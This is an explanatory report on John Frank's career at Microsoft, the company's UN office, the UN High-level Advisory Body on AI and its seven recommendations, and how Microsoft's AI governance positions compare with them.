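# John Frank, Microsoft's UN office and the UN's Advisory Body on AI

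## Who John Frank is, and what the UN's Advisory Body on AI was

John Frank is a lawyer who founded Microsoft's office at the United Nations in 2020. He left Microsoft in April 2022 to run public affairs at the DNA-sequencing company Illumina (2022), starting on 18 April. Eighteen months later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, created the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts, to recommend how countries should govern artificial intelligence together. The group published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), 29 months after Frank's move. Frank therefore never spoke for Microsoft about the Advisory Body's proposals. Chris Sharrock, who later led the UN office, and other colleagues gave the company's response.

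### Frank's career at Microsoft

Frank joined Microsoft in Paris in September 1994 and worked at first on competition law, software licensing and internet regulation, according to the United Nations' short biography, *John Frank*. From 1996 to 2002 he headed the company's legal and corporate affairs group for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. He then spent 13 years at headquarters in Redmond, Washington, as deputy general counsel and chief of staff to Brad Smith, now Microsoft's president. In November 2015 he went to Brussels to lead the company's dealings with the European Union. His work there focused on cloud computing law but also covered AI ethics, cybersecurity, privacy and police access to data, according to the UN Foundation's *John Frank*. AI policy was therefore already a small part of his work before he reached the UN.

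In Brussels, Frank also gained experience in the kind of diplomacy he would later practise in New York. He worked with the French government on launching the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, according to *John Frank*, a profile from the American think tank CNAS. The Paris Call is a set of principles for behaviour online that states, companies and civil society groups can sign. People at the UN call such arrangements multistakeholder, meaning that companies, civil society and technical experts take part alongside governments.

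### The UN office and who led it

Microsoft (2020) announced the office on 17 January 2020, with Frank in charge from 1 March and reporting directly to Smith. His team would build relationships with UN agencies and national delegations, look for joint projects, and argue for the UN's priorities inside Microsoft. It would also support the Microsoft teams that dealt with the UN on "policy and business issues". UN agencies use Microsoft's technology, and another unit of the company, Tech for Social Impact, helps them do so. When the office later commented on how the UN should approach AI, it therefore spoke for a company that builds AI and also works for the UN.

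The office opened in New York, with staff also in Geneva. In an interview that Microsoft (2020) published that October, Frank said he believed it was the first of its kind. The office was originally called UN Affairs, and by the time Frank left, his title also included "International Organizations". The team now works from New York, Geneva and Paris, according to *Mr. Chris Sharrock*, a biography from the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC).

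Sharrock is a former British ambassador to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compares economic policies. According to a disclosure from HM Treasury (2022), he left the British civil service on 30 September 2021 to become a senior director on Microsoft's UN Affairs team. He therefore probably worked under Frank for some months. The exact date he took over the team is not public. The earliest dated evidence that he led it is a blog post of 13 September 2022, Microsoft's *Working together on a resilient foundation for the Sustainable Development Goals* (2022), in which he wrote as vice president that he had the honour of leading the team. He therefore took over within five months of Frank's departure. Sharrock still held the post in 2025, when he gave an interview at the Paris Peace Forum for GZERO Media's *AI access, policy, and education*.

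Frank was one of several people at Microsoft who wrote about the UN while he ran the office. The company's blog page on the United Nations shows seven posts from that period. Frank signed two of them, in September 2020 and April 2021, and colleagues who worked on cybersecurity diplomacy, human rights, anti-corruption and internet access signed the other five.

### The Advisory Body

Guterres proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, in his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. Frank set up Microsoft's UN office the same year. As Microsoft's representative, he could have held a view on whether the UN should have such a body, but not on its membership or recommendations, because neither existed yet.

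Guterres announced the group at a press conference in New York on 26 October 2023. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists government officials, professors, and people from civil society and industry. Google, OpenAI, Sony, Hugging Face and Microsoft each had an employee in the group. Microsoft's was Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer. The 39 members came from 33 countries, and the UN chose them from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Carme Artigas, who was Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation when the group began, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, co-chaired it.

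Guterres gave the members 12 months to analyse the international governance of AI and make recommendations. They could only advise, so their recommendations did not bind governments or companies, and any new UN institution would need the agreement of member states. Members served in a personal capacity and did not commit their employers to anything. They described the final report as a "majority consensus" in which no member had to endorse every point. An executive's membership is therefore poor evidence of their company's position.

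The members met in person in New York on 7 and 8 December 2023 and published an interim report that month, less than two months after they started work. *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) argued that the world had a "global governance deficit" on AI and set out principles for fixing it. It said AI governance should include all countries, serve the public interest, develop in step with rules on data, involve companies and civil society, and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. It also described functions that international institutions might need to perform, but left most of the detail of those institutions for later.

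In the first half of 2024, the members held 18 detailed sessions on particular issues with more than 500 experts, received over 250 written submissions, and asked around 350 specialists for their views on AI risks. They met again in Geneva in March and in Singapore in May. They had planned to finish by August, but the final report came out on 19 September, with a press release, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024).

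Its best-known finding is that 118 of the UN's 193 member states had joined none of the seven AI initiatives the members examined, all from outside the UN. These included the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration from the 2023 summit on AI safety in Britain. Seven countries had joined all seven. The 118 included 48 of the 54 African states and none of the 29 states in the UN's Western European and Others group.

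The choice of texts partly explains this result. One of the seven was a statement by ministers of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, so no country outside the G7 could have a full score. The members also left out the UN's own texts, such as the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO adopted in 2021. They therefore measured exclusion from agreements among smaller groups of countries, not from all diplomacy on AI. The result was still a fair argument for holding some of the discussion at the UN, where all 118 countries have a seat.

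### The seven recommendations

The members proposed seven new arrangements, which were meant to work together:

1. An international scientific panel on AI. Independent experts, serving as volunteers, would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new dangers appeared.
2. A policy dialogue on AI governance. Governments and other interested groups would meet twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings, to compare their approaches, share information about serious AI incidents if they wished, and discuss the panel's reports.
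3. An AI standards exchange. Standards organisations, technology companies, civil society and members of the panel would keep a register of definitions and of standards for testing AI systems, and would identify what was missing from it.
4. A capacity development network. Training centres affiliated with the UN would pool expertise, computing power and data for public officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs.
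5. A global fund for AI. An independently run fund would collect money and contributions in kind from governments and private donors, and would spend them on computing, data sets and testing tools for countries that lacked them.
6. A global AI data framework. A UN agency, perhaps the commission that drafts model trade laws, would start a process to agree common definitions and principles for the data on which developers train AI, including standards for recording where the data came from.
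7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat. A small staff reporting to the Secretary-General would support the other six arrangements, keep in touch with companies and civil society, and coordinate the UN's own agencies.

Companies would contribute to the policy dialogue, sit on the standards exchange and, if they chose, donate computing power or models to the fund, but the experts on the scientific panel would serve as individuals. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI still wanted companies to share more information, because firms with expensive AI laboratories know things about the technology that most governments do not.

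None of the seven recommendations would have let the UN license an AI system, inspect a laboratory or punish a developer. The members considered stronger institutions with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement, and discussed whether the world might need an international AI agency. They decided to propose light arrangements first and leave the stronger powers for a time when the risks were more acute. A company that disliked binding international rules would have had little to worry about in the list, so support for the recommendations is only limited evidence of where a company stands on regulation.

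### Assessing evidence and comparing rules

The scientific panel and the policy dialogue would both bring people to the UN to talk about AI, but they have different jobs. A scientific panel assesses evidence. Its members might examine, for instance, how well current tests detect whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, and report where researchers agree and what nobody yet knows. They would not decide whether a government should require such tests.

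That question belongs in a policy dialogue, where a country that requires the tests could explain its law to one that does not, and the two might find that they could accept each other's results. This kind of arrangement is called interoperability, and it lets countries keep their own rules while giving a developer that meets one country's rules credit towards meeting another's. The Advisory Body made interoperability one of the dialogue's purposes.

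The members modeled the panel and the dialogue on climate policy, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews the science and governments take its findings to the yearly UN climate conference. The proposed panel is fairly similar to the IPCC. The dialogue is less like the climate conference, where governments negotiate commitments and adopted a treaty in Paris in 2015. Participants in the dialogue would share practices and look for common understandings without negotiating anything, and a government that wasn't persuaded could carry on as before.

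### The Global Digital Compact

Heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024, three days after the final report appeared. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a slide presentation by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, records the date. The Compact covers digital technology in general, including AI, and governments adopted it alongside a broader text, the Pact for the Future. The Compact is not a treaty, but it carried the political commitment of member states, whereas the Advisory Body could only advise.

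The Compact included three of the seven recommendations: the scientific panel, the policy dialogue, which became the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and, more tentatively, the global fund. Ebba Busch, deputy prime minister of Sweden, which had led the negotiations together with Zambia, described these elements the day before the adoption, in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *A Digital Future for All (afternoon sessions)* (2024). She said governments would launch the dialogue but only encourage the creation of a fund. The negotiations had by then lasted about 18 months, so the Advisory Body's ideas probably reached the negotiators through its interim report and consultations well before the final text was out. Governments had to negotiate separately how the panel and the dialogue would work.

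## What Frank said about AI rules and UN cooperation, 2018 to 2022

Most of Frank's known remarks about AI date from his years in Brussels. After he moved to the UN job, he talked about cooperation in general, and about internet access, cybersecurity and the pandemic. The main sources for his views on AI rules are therefore one article and one podcast. The posts and interviews in which he gave his views on the UN do not mention AI.

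### AI rules in Europe

AI was a small part of what Frank wrote in Brussels. Microsoft's list of his posts on EU policy has nine entries between September 2017 and November 2019. Three are about police access to data and two are about AI. One of the AI posts, from 26 September 2018, is titled "AI and us: time to frame the conversation". It is not clear from the title what rules, if any, he wanted.

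On 26 February 2019, Frank gave the opening address at an exhibition of AI projects in Helsinki. The exhibition was part of a conference on AI, human rights and democracy that Finland organised with the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the European Union. *Governing the Game Changer* (2019), the Council of Europe's report on the conference, has one sentence on the opening, which says that Microsoft drew attention to the responsibilities of private companies that develop AI and to current efforts to meet them. The report does not give a position on regulation from the address, and the Council of Europe's page of speeches from the conference does not include Frank's.

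In an opinion article for the German news site FOCUS Online that September, Frank said legally binding European rules on AI were urgently needed. The English version, Microsoft's *The stakes are too high to let facial recognition regulation slide* (2019), now carries his later UN title, but he wrote it while he ran the company's EU affairs. He noted that Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, wanted such rules to make AI serve humanity. Ursula von der Leyen, who was about to become president of the European Commission, had promised AI legislation within her first hundred days. The rest of Frank's argument was about facial recognition.

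Frank wrote that high-level principles could give direction but "aren't enough", and that facial recognition needed binding regulation immediately. He argued that the technology's newness was a reason to act, though he expected some readers to object that it was too new to regulate. Without a legal minimum, he wrote, there could be a race to the bottom. He also thought that lawmakers who waited for the first serious abuses would be too late to prevent them.

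His proposals were most specific on bias. Researchers had found that facial recognition made more mistakes with women and racial minorities, and there was no way to check how the services on sale performed. Frank wanted laws requiring developers to disclose what their systems could and could not do, and he wanted independent experts to test the systems for accuracy and bias. If police, courts, employers or lenders came to rely on the technology, he wanted documentation of the data behind it and a human review of each decision. He was vaguer about surveillance. He warned that someone could use facial recognition to follow anyone anywhere, and asked politicians to think about where and whether to allow it, but he named no use that the law should prohibit.

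The article is good evidence that Frank accepted binding law on AI, because the duties he proposed would have applied to companies like Microsoft. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to want a legal minimum for its competitors, since it had already adopted its own principles for facial recognition.

Frank returned to the subject in a podcast published on 15 January 2020, two days before Microsoft announced his UN appointment. Lilkov (2020) interviewed him for the Martens Centre, a Brussels think tank, in *The European society at a technological juncture with John Frank, Microsoft*. According to Microsoft's summary of the episode, Frank considered ethics an essential foundation, because "society is not going to accept technology that doesn't reflect our social values." According to the same summary, Microsoft supported regulating facial recognition, and Frank himself thought that the risks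 did not justify banning every use in Europe and that each use needed separate consideration.

Brad Smith, Frank's superior, also opposed a general ban. Smith preferred to identify specific problems and ban the uses that caused them, according to ITPro's *Microsoft disagrees with EU facial-recognition ban*. Frank's case-by-case approach could have included bans on particular uses, although the summary does not mention any he supported.

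### What Microsoft told the UN in 2019

In the same month as Frank's article, Microsoft sent the UN a more cautious message about AI. The Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, a different group from the later Advisory Body, had published *The Age of Digital Interdependence*. The report's recommendations included audits and certification schemes to check whether AI systems met engineering and ethical standards.

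Microsoft (2019) replied that such schemes would be useful, but that "locking in" particular schemes at that stage of the technology might be premature. It suggested that the UN concentrate on sharing good practice between sectors and on how companies could be accountable enough to earn public confidence. It also recommended joining OECD-coordinated activities, since 42 countries had adopted the OECD's AI principles. More generally, Microsoft saw a central role for "soft governance", meaning tools that are not legally binding, such as values and principles.

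The reply has no named author, and Frank was still in charge of EU affairs when Microsoft sent it, so it is not evidence of his own opinion. In his article, Frank wanted European law to require outside testing of one technology with documented faults. In the reply, Microsoft advised the UN against settling too early on a method for auditing every kind of AI. These positions are compatible, but someone who read only the reply would not guess that a Microsoft vice president was calling for binding rules that month.

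The panel had offered three designs for improving cooperation on digital policy, and Microsoft preferred the one that built on the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting where anyone can discuss internet policy. It argued that the forum worked because participants could exchange views without having to negotiate a text, and that formal or binding outputs might spoil this. It asked the UN to fund the forum from its regular budget, because voluntary donations had left the forum short of money. On human rights online, Microsoft proposed a catalogue of states' existing duties, which could show whether new agreements were needed to fill any gaps.

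### The case for multistakeholder cooperation

Frank's main theme at the UN was that governments could not solve global problems by themselves. He made this argument in Microsoft's *Our interconnected world requires collective action* on 17 September 2020. He wrote that progress on public health, the environment or cybersecurity required both cooperation between governments and projects that included companies and civil society.

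In the October 2020 interview with Microsoft's own news site, he also argued for including companies because they had the staff and technical support to carry out projects as well as talk about policy. He cited the Christchurch Call, a joint effort by governments and technology companies against terrorist content online, as an example of the model he preferred. He accepted a limit on Microsoft's role, saying "We're not a government; we don't pretend to be" and that the company was not invited to some things.

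Frank was open about the company's interest in working with the UN. At an online panel during the General Assembly in September 2021, he said that businesses wanted the UN to succeed and that its success was "good for us" as well as the world, according to Microsoft's *Climate change, the digital divide and public health* (2021). But an organisation that gives companies a larger part in policy also gives them more influence over rules that will apply to them. Frank's remark about not being a government only partly addresses this concern. In his 2020 interviews, he did not explain how the UN should weigh a large company's views against those of a charity or a small country with far fewer staff.

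His September 2020 post listed seven priorities for Microsoft's work with the UN:

- human rights
- environmental sustainability
- democracy and peace in cyberspace
- jobs and economic growth
- education
- broadband access
- better digital tools for UN organisations

AI is not among them. It also does not come up in the October interview or in a longer one that Frank gave in 2020 to USCIB, which represents American businesses in international organisations. The closest he came to mentioning it was to say he hoped the UN and its agencies would achieve more with "computer and data science".

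Two years before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, AI was a much smaller subject in diplomacy, and the office's priorities did not include it. The omission shows what the office was for at the start, but it is weak evidence about whether Frank thought the UN should deal with AI.

He did think that international institutions needed reform. In the same post he wrote that a series of crises had exposed how fragile they were, and that countries had not yet agreed on what to change. He did not propose a plan of his own. In Microsoft's *Human-centered connectivity at the United Nations* (2021), he called the UN essential for leading multistakeholder work because of its central role in addressing global problems and its power to bring people together. That post was about internet access. He wanted governments to count the people who used and could afford a connection, not just the area networks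 covered.

### A sequence for rules in cyberspace

Frank's most detailed remarks on international rules concerned cybersecurity. Norine Kennedy, the interviewer from USCIB, told him that the association's members worried about efforts by Russia, China and others to obtain a binding UN cybersecurity treaty. She asked how to build support for "our view" that such a treaty could do more harm than good. Frank responded by describing a sequence of steps, without endorsing or rejecting that view.

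Frank began with countries' capacity to deal with cybersecurity. He said discussions in a UN working group on the subject had shown that countries wanted to get better at understanding it and protecting themselves. He also said more of them needed to be able to participate fully in policy debates. A government without cybersecurity specialists can sign an agreement, but it will struggle to assess the text or carry it out.

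Governments and others should also turn principles they had already agreed on into concrete norms and practices. A norm is an agreed expectation of behaviour that is not legally binding in itself. A principle might be that states should not interfere in each other's elections. To make it concrete, election officials would need to know what counts as interference, how to detect it and whom to tell.

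Only after that, Frank said, "we can evaluate how to approach new legal instruments." He did not promise a treaty or say how to tell when the earlier work was complete. Someone who opposed a treaty could therefore accept his sequence and keep arguing that the norms needed more time.

President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Paris Call, which Frank had worked on in Brussels, on 12 November 2018 at that year's Internet Governance Forum. New America's *Five Things You Need to Know About France's New Cyber Norm Proposal* (2018) described it as essentially an international agreement on cyber norms. France had organised it after several years of failed talks between governments, and neither China nor Russia joined at the launch, as Fortune (2018) reported.

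A year later, Frank reviewed its progress in Microsoft's *Paris Call* (2019). The number of signatories had nearly tripled to more than 1,000, including 74 states and over 600 companies and other private bodies. They supported nine principles, and some had begun projects to put these into practice. Microsoft and the Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American group that studies foreign interference, had started a project on protecting elections. Its members would identify good practice and help others to adopt it, combining work on norms with capacity building. Another project aimed to improve basic security habits among the signatories.

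Frank also argued that the United States should sign the Paris Call. He wrote that its government had already endorsed most of the norms behind the Call and should find the one new commitment, on protecting elections, easy to accept. More than 130 American signatories, including the states of Colorado, Virginia and Washington, joined before the national government did.

The results support part of Frank's case, because a flexible arrangement attracted many supporters quickly while talks between governments alone were struggling. The German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms* makes a similar argument about the limits of those talks. But Frank was generous in describing the signatures as evidence of a global consensus. The 74 states were fewer than 40% of the UN's members, and the United States and India had still not joined. The Paris Call also remained a set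 of voluntary principles, so it cannot show whether norms eventually lead to law.

### Whether the sequence applies to AI

In the interview, Frank applied this sequence only to cybersecurity. Extending it to AI is an inference that should not be attributed to him.

There are some reasons to think he might have accepted it. Microsoft had proposed a similar order for AI around the start of 2018, in a passage quoted by Digital Journal. The company said that people first needed some agreement on values and principles, then good practices for applying them, and that it would become clearer which laws made sense only after that. Many countries also lack AI specialists, just as they lack cybersecurity specialists. The Advisory Body later recommended something close to this order, with training, funding and dialogue first, leaving stronger powers for later.

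Frank's article on facial recognition is the best reason to doubt that he believed law should always come last. In it he rejected the idea that lawmakers should wait for a young technology to mature, and he wanted binding rules while the principles were still fairly new.

The most likely explanation is that the two cases involve different kinds of law. Norms in cyberspace mostly concern what states do to each other, so a treaty needs the consent of the governments it is meant to restrain. Rules on facial recognition mostly cover what companies sell and how police forces and other customers use it, so the European Union can pass them for its own market without waiting for China or the United States to agree. The sequence therefore applies, at most, to agreements on AI between governments, and is no reason to think that Frank wanted the EU or individual countries to delay their own laws.

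### The 2020 Roadmap and Frank's later silence

The UN followed up the 2019 panel's work with round-table discussions, and Microsoft helped lead the part on digital trust and security. Guterres's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation followed in June 2020. It set out eight areas for action and proposed an advisory body on AI.

Frank welcomed the Roadmap in the USCIB interview. He said it embraced the multistakeholder approach that Microsoft and the association had supported for years, and he looked forward to the appointment of a UN technology envoy. He wanted the UN to focus on affordable broadband, human rights, an open internet and security skills for countries still building their digital infrastructure. He did not comment on the proposed AI body. Kennedy's question had mentioned connectivity, privacy, human rights and cybersecurity but not AI, so we can infer little from Frank's silence about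 whether he liked the idea.

His remaining statements from the UN job covered the same broad themes. According to Microsoft, he said at a September 2021 event on data and development that everyone had an interest in making sure "their social values are a framework" for how their society developed. He had said much the same about AI on the podcast in Brussels, but this time he was talking about information technology and data science in general.

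Frank left Microsoft the following April. General searches under his name found no remarks from him on AI governance after that date, and no public comment on the Advisory Body or its report. He may have discussed them at an event that had no transcript.

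## How Microsoft responded to the Advisory Body, 2023 to 2024

Microsoft responded to the Advisory Body in several documents, most of which the company published before the final report. The main ones are two submissions to UN consultations, a book and a blog post by Chris Sharrock. All of them date from after Frank's departure.

### The submissions of 2023

In April 2023, six months before Guterres announced the Advisory Body, Microsoft responded to a UN consultation on the planned Global Digital Compact. The submission has no named author. Microsoft (2023) wrote that AI needed "new rules of the road" and that self-regulation could help prepare for new laws but not replace them, because some organisations would not choose to behave responsibly. It wanted regulation to focus on the riskiest uses and follow international standards, including the OECD's work. It also wanted laws to specify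 what companies must achieve but let them decide how.

As in 2019, Microsoft favoured the Internet Governance Forum as a place for discussion, and it promised to keep donating to the forum's trust fund. It did not ask the UN to create a new institution for AI.

The second submission, on the Pact for the Future, lists Ben Wallis, a director of technology policy, as Microsoft's contact. It is undated, but its latest link is to a page from 16 November 2023, and Microsoft described the Advisory Body's appointment as recent. The company said it had welcomed the appointment, and that the group's recommendations would be "a vital input" to the summit where governments were due to adopt the Pact. The group had not yet made any recommendations, so Microsoft was supporting the process and not any particular result. Microsoft also asked for the Pact to prepare the way for a lasting framework for AI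 governance, and added human control of AI to its earlier principles.

It is not clear whether Microsoft sent the UN separate comments on the interim report that December.

### The book and Sharrock's statement

Microsoft gave the fullest account of its position in *Global Governance*, a book it released in May 2024, between the Advisory Body's interim and final reports. Brad Smith and Natasha Crampton signed the foreword. Outside experts contributed studies of existing institutions, including the IPCC and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets safety standards for air travel.

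In its own chapter, Microsoft set three aims for international work on AI: managing the most serious risks, making national rules interoperable, and spreading AI's benefits widely. It cited the interim report for the questions the Advisory Body was considering, but did not say there whether it agreed with the report.

Sharrock gave Microsoft's comment on the final report in *Microsoft at the 79th session of United Nations General Assembly*. The post must date from between 19 and 22 September 2024, because he mentioned the final report as published and the Compact as not yet adopted. Most of the post is about internet access, training and Microsoft's own projects, and only one paragraph mentions the Advisory Body.

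In that paragraph, Sharrock noted that the group had issued its report, then listed positions that Microsoft had held "throughout". He wrote that the company "supports a shared scientific understanding of AI's risks and benefits" and had stressed interoperability and inclusive progress. He described the report and that year's General Assembly as "just a stage in the journey" and referred readers to the book for more of Microsoft's thinking.

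The sentence about science comes closest to an endorsement. The proposed scientific panel would be one way to reach a shared understanding, but joint research by governments' AI safety institutes could be another. Sharrock did not choose between them and endorsed none of the seven recommendations by name. His silence is not good evidence that Microsoft opposed any of them, because three days is a short time for a large company to agree on a position.

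### Microsoft's positions and the seven recommendations

A comparison with the recommendations has to rely mostly on the earlier documents. In the table, "supported" means Microsoft had backed both the aim and a similar arrangement. "Partly supported" means it had backed the aim but preferred a different arrangement or proposed none.

| Recommendation | Microsoft's position | Basis |
|---|---|---|
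| Scientific panel | Supported | In its book, Microsoft called the IPCC an "exemplary model" for building scientific consensus. |
| Policy dialogue | Partly supported | Microsoft wanted governments to make their rules interoperable, but looked mainly to the G7 and OECD for this. |
| Standards exchange | Partly supported | Microsoft wanted common standards from existing standards organisations and safety institutes. |
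| Capacity development network | Supported | Microsoft wanted an international network to widen access to AI infrastructure and skills. |
| Global fund | Partly supported | Microsoft said that investment by groups of countries was needed, without proposing a global fund. |
| Data framework | Not addressed | In its submissions, Microsoft discussed privacy, open data and data flows, but not common rules for training data. |
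| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Not addressed | Microsoft took no position in its submissions or in Sharrock's post. |

These ideas matched views that Microsoft already held, but the overlap does not show that Microsoft endorsed the UN's versions or would have paid for them.

Microsoft suggested stricter rules for the most powerful AI models than the Advisory Body, which did not recommend any licensing. In the book, Microsoft suggested that developers should have to notify their home governments before training such a model, and that governments should share this information. Companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power would need a licence and would check that their customers had notified the authorities.

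Microsoft therefore did not want only light rules. But national governments, not the UN, would hold these powers. Microsoft also rents out computing power, so it would need a licence itself, and it could bear the cost more easily than a small competitor.

### Certifying a system once

Microsoft mainly asked for interoperability. Smith (2023), in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, argued for a framework that would connect national rules, so that a system certified as safe in one jurisdiction could also qualify as safe in another. Microsoft repeated this almost word for word in its Pact submission, but changed "multilateral framework" to "global framework". Smith compared the idea to aviation, where common standards let an aircraft fly from Brussels to New York without being refitted.

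In the book, Microsoft argued that conflicting rules make companies spend money on paperwork that they could spend on safety. It also argued that these rules keep small firms out of foreign markets. One of its examples was BeeOdiversity, a Belgian start-up that uses AI to analyse pollen from bees and advises farmers in Oregon, European water utilities and a brewer's operations in South Africa.

European and American rules on AI had already begun to diverge. The EU's AI Act put general-purpose models in a stricter category if developers used more than 10^25 computing operations to train them. An American executive order then in force required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26.

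A hypothetical company makes software to find lung cancer on chest scans and wants to sell it in Countries A, B and C. Country A requires the software to find 90% of cancers. Its regulator tests the software on scans from 1,000 people with lung cancer and approves it because it finds 940. Country B also requires 90%, but it requires separate results for women, older patients and people scanned on older machines. Country C requires 95%.

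Country B could accept Country A's test if the regulator broke down the results by group and they were good enough. Country C could also accept the test as evidence, but the product would fail because 94% is below Country C's minimum. The company would save the cost of another trial but still be unable to sell there. Country C would have to lower its standard to accept the certificate itself.

Even to share test results, the three regulators would have to agree on several things:

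- which version of the software they are approving, and whether it is for screening healthy people or for helping doctors with patients who are already ill
- how to test it, including how many false alarms to allow, since software that flagged every scan would find every cancer
- which laboratories can run the tests, and who inspects them
- how large an update has to be before the company must repeat the tests
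- how quickly to report failures to each other, and whether a suspension in one country applies in the others

In the book, Microsoft described mutual recognition agreements under which a product certified in one country can be sold in the others without further certification, and noted that the EU has such agreements for medical devices, machinery and marine equipment. In the Pact submission, it did not say whether it wanted countries to accept each other's decisions in this way or only each other's evidence.

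More narrowly, the AI Act allows the EU to make agreements that let testing organisations in other countries assess products. Those organisations have to meet the Act's requirements and apply European rules. A company could then get its European approval at home.

Progress since then has been limited. Microsoft said in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) that alignment between jurisdictions was still uncertain and that it had analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

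### The G7 Hiroshima Process

Microsoft expected the G7 to do much of the early work on interoperability. The G7 launched the Hiroshima Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. Its recommendations for developers include evaluating their systems, contributing to international technical standards and giving priority to problems such as climate change and health. Smith had supported a code of this kind in June, arguing that principles could help even if they were not binding at first.

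In March 2024, G7 ministers asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies followed the Hiroshima AI code of conduct. The OECD developed a questionnaire and tested it with 20 organisations in 10 countries, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. Reporting opened in February 2025, and 19 organisations took part in the first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*.

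Microsoft had hoped that this reporting would give national regulators common terms and document templates. If several countries accepted the same document, a developer could write it once. This modest kind of interoperability would be easier to achieve than getting countries to recognise each other's certificates.

Microsoft's own report appeared on 15 April 2025. In Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company listed three abilities that lead it to examine a model more closely:

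- giving significant help to someone developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- giving significant help with highly destructive cyberattacks
- completing expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research

Microsoft said it would pause development and deployment if it could not reduce a risk enough. It also explained that it automates some of its testing by having one AI model play a hostile user and another grade the responses. Staff compare those grades with ones given by people. It acknowledged that scientifically valid methods for evaluating generative AI were still at an early stage, and that many widely used benchmarks translated poorly to real-world settings.

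The report is a public statement that critics can later compare with Microsoft's conduct, but it is weak evidence of compliance. According to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD checks that an organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links, but does not verify the answers. It can remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report.

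Companies also helped design the questions. Leading AI developers advised on the first version, according to the OECD's *G7 reporting framework*, and Microsoft contributed to the task force behind the second. The OECD (2026) launched the second version in May 2026, with a shorter process meant to attract smaller firms. The OECD web page lists 31 reports dated 2 October 2026, including Microsoft's second report.

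### Who would do what

Microsoft wanted binding rules to come mainly from national or EU law. Its *Governing AI* (2023) proposed licences for highly capable models, preferably issued by a new government agency. It also proposed that the law require "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure such as power grids, so that people could keep control in an emergency. Smith supported the AI Act's approach of placing heavier duties on riskier systems.

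The G7 was to agree on a code among a fairly small group of governments. The OECD would monitor the code and help work out how to apply it in detail, building on its own AI principles. Microsoft looked to the UN for wider agreement and participation. In the book, it said a General Assembly resolution of March 2024 had extended support for the Hiroshima code's approach to all member states. It also saw the UN as a place to promote AI for development.

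Microsoft wanted the most demanding technical work, on the most dangerous AI capabilities, done outside the UN by a network of national AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries were setting up. The institutes would develop common safety standards and tests, and each government would enforce them on its own companies.

Some of these responsibilities overlapped. Microsoft praised the IPCC as a model for assessing science but also suggested that the safety institutes could help set the research questions. It did not explain whose view a regulator should follow if a scientific panel and the institutes disagreed about a test. It also expected standards to come from several places, but did not say how countries without a safety institute would influence them.

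Microsoft also changed its thinking about new institutions. In June 2023, Smith suggested that some high-risk systems might need international regulatory agencies modelled on ICAO. By May 2024, the company thought it more useful to ask which functions were needed than which institution to copy.

Others also left these questions open. In a working paper, the American think tank Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that no single global body could handle AI and said that many people expected several overlapping ones. It noted that the Advisory Body's interim report did not address how closely these bodies should be linked.

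### Objections to Microsoft's approach

Mutual recognition could favour the weakest regulator. If a certificate from one country were valid in every market, developers would have a reason to apply wherever the test was easiest, and stricter countries would lose control over what their citizens use.

Supporters can reply that countries would first agree on a minimum standard and check each other's work. In aviation, states audit one another and can restrict access to their markets when they find serious problems. Microsoft proposed a similar system for advanced models, with international standards and approval from either home governments or accredited assessors.

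This reply works if the standard is demanding and countries have enough specialists to check one another. Many countries lack those specialists, a problem Frank had raised about cybersecurity in 2020. Until they have them, it would be safer for countries to share test results and make their own decisions. A country with no AI regulator might still gain from relying on a competent foreign one, provided it could withdraw a product that caused harm.

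A second objection is that most countries take no part in making G7 rules. Smith's 2023 proposal for shared principles named the EU, the United States, the rest of the G7, India and Indonesia. Other governments could endorse the result later, but only after the G7 had chosen which questions to address.

The main argument for starting with a small group is speed. The G7 agreed on its code within about five months, and 49 countries had joined a group of supporters by May 2024. Civil society groups later gained a formal role too, when ten organisations joined a partners' community in October 2025, according to *Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) by CAIDP, one of the ten.

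The reporting organisations on the OECD list still come from only 11 countries, none of them in Africa or Latin America. The G7 was a reasonable place to try out a voluntary questionnaire, but that does not give its members the authority to set standards for everyone else. Other countries should be able to change the code before they are expected to build it into their own laws.

The third objection is that Crampton was a member of the Advisory Body while Microsoft was trying to influence UN policy on AI. Sharrock wrote that Microsoft was the only private company that gave its views at every opportunity open to outsiders during work on the Global Digital Compact. The Compact was a separate process, but it covered some of the same proposals. Crampton also signed the foreword to Microsoft's book on global AI governance while the Advisory Body was still writing its final report.

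Crampton was one of 39 advisers, all serving in a personal capacity. The UN had published her job title, so her connection to Microsoft was public. There were good reasons to include people who knew how companies build and test AI.

These points make it unlikely that Microsoft controlled the result, but they do not remove the conflict of interest. Someone who serves in a personal capacity still has an employer with money at stake, and may know more about the discussions than outsiders lobbying on the same subject.

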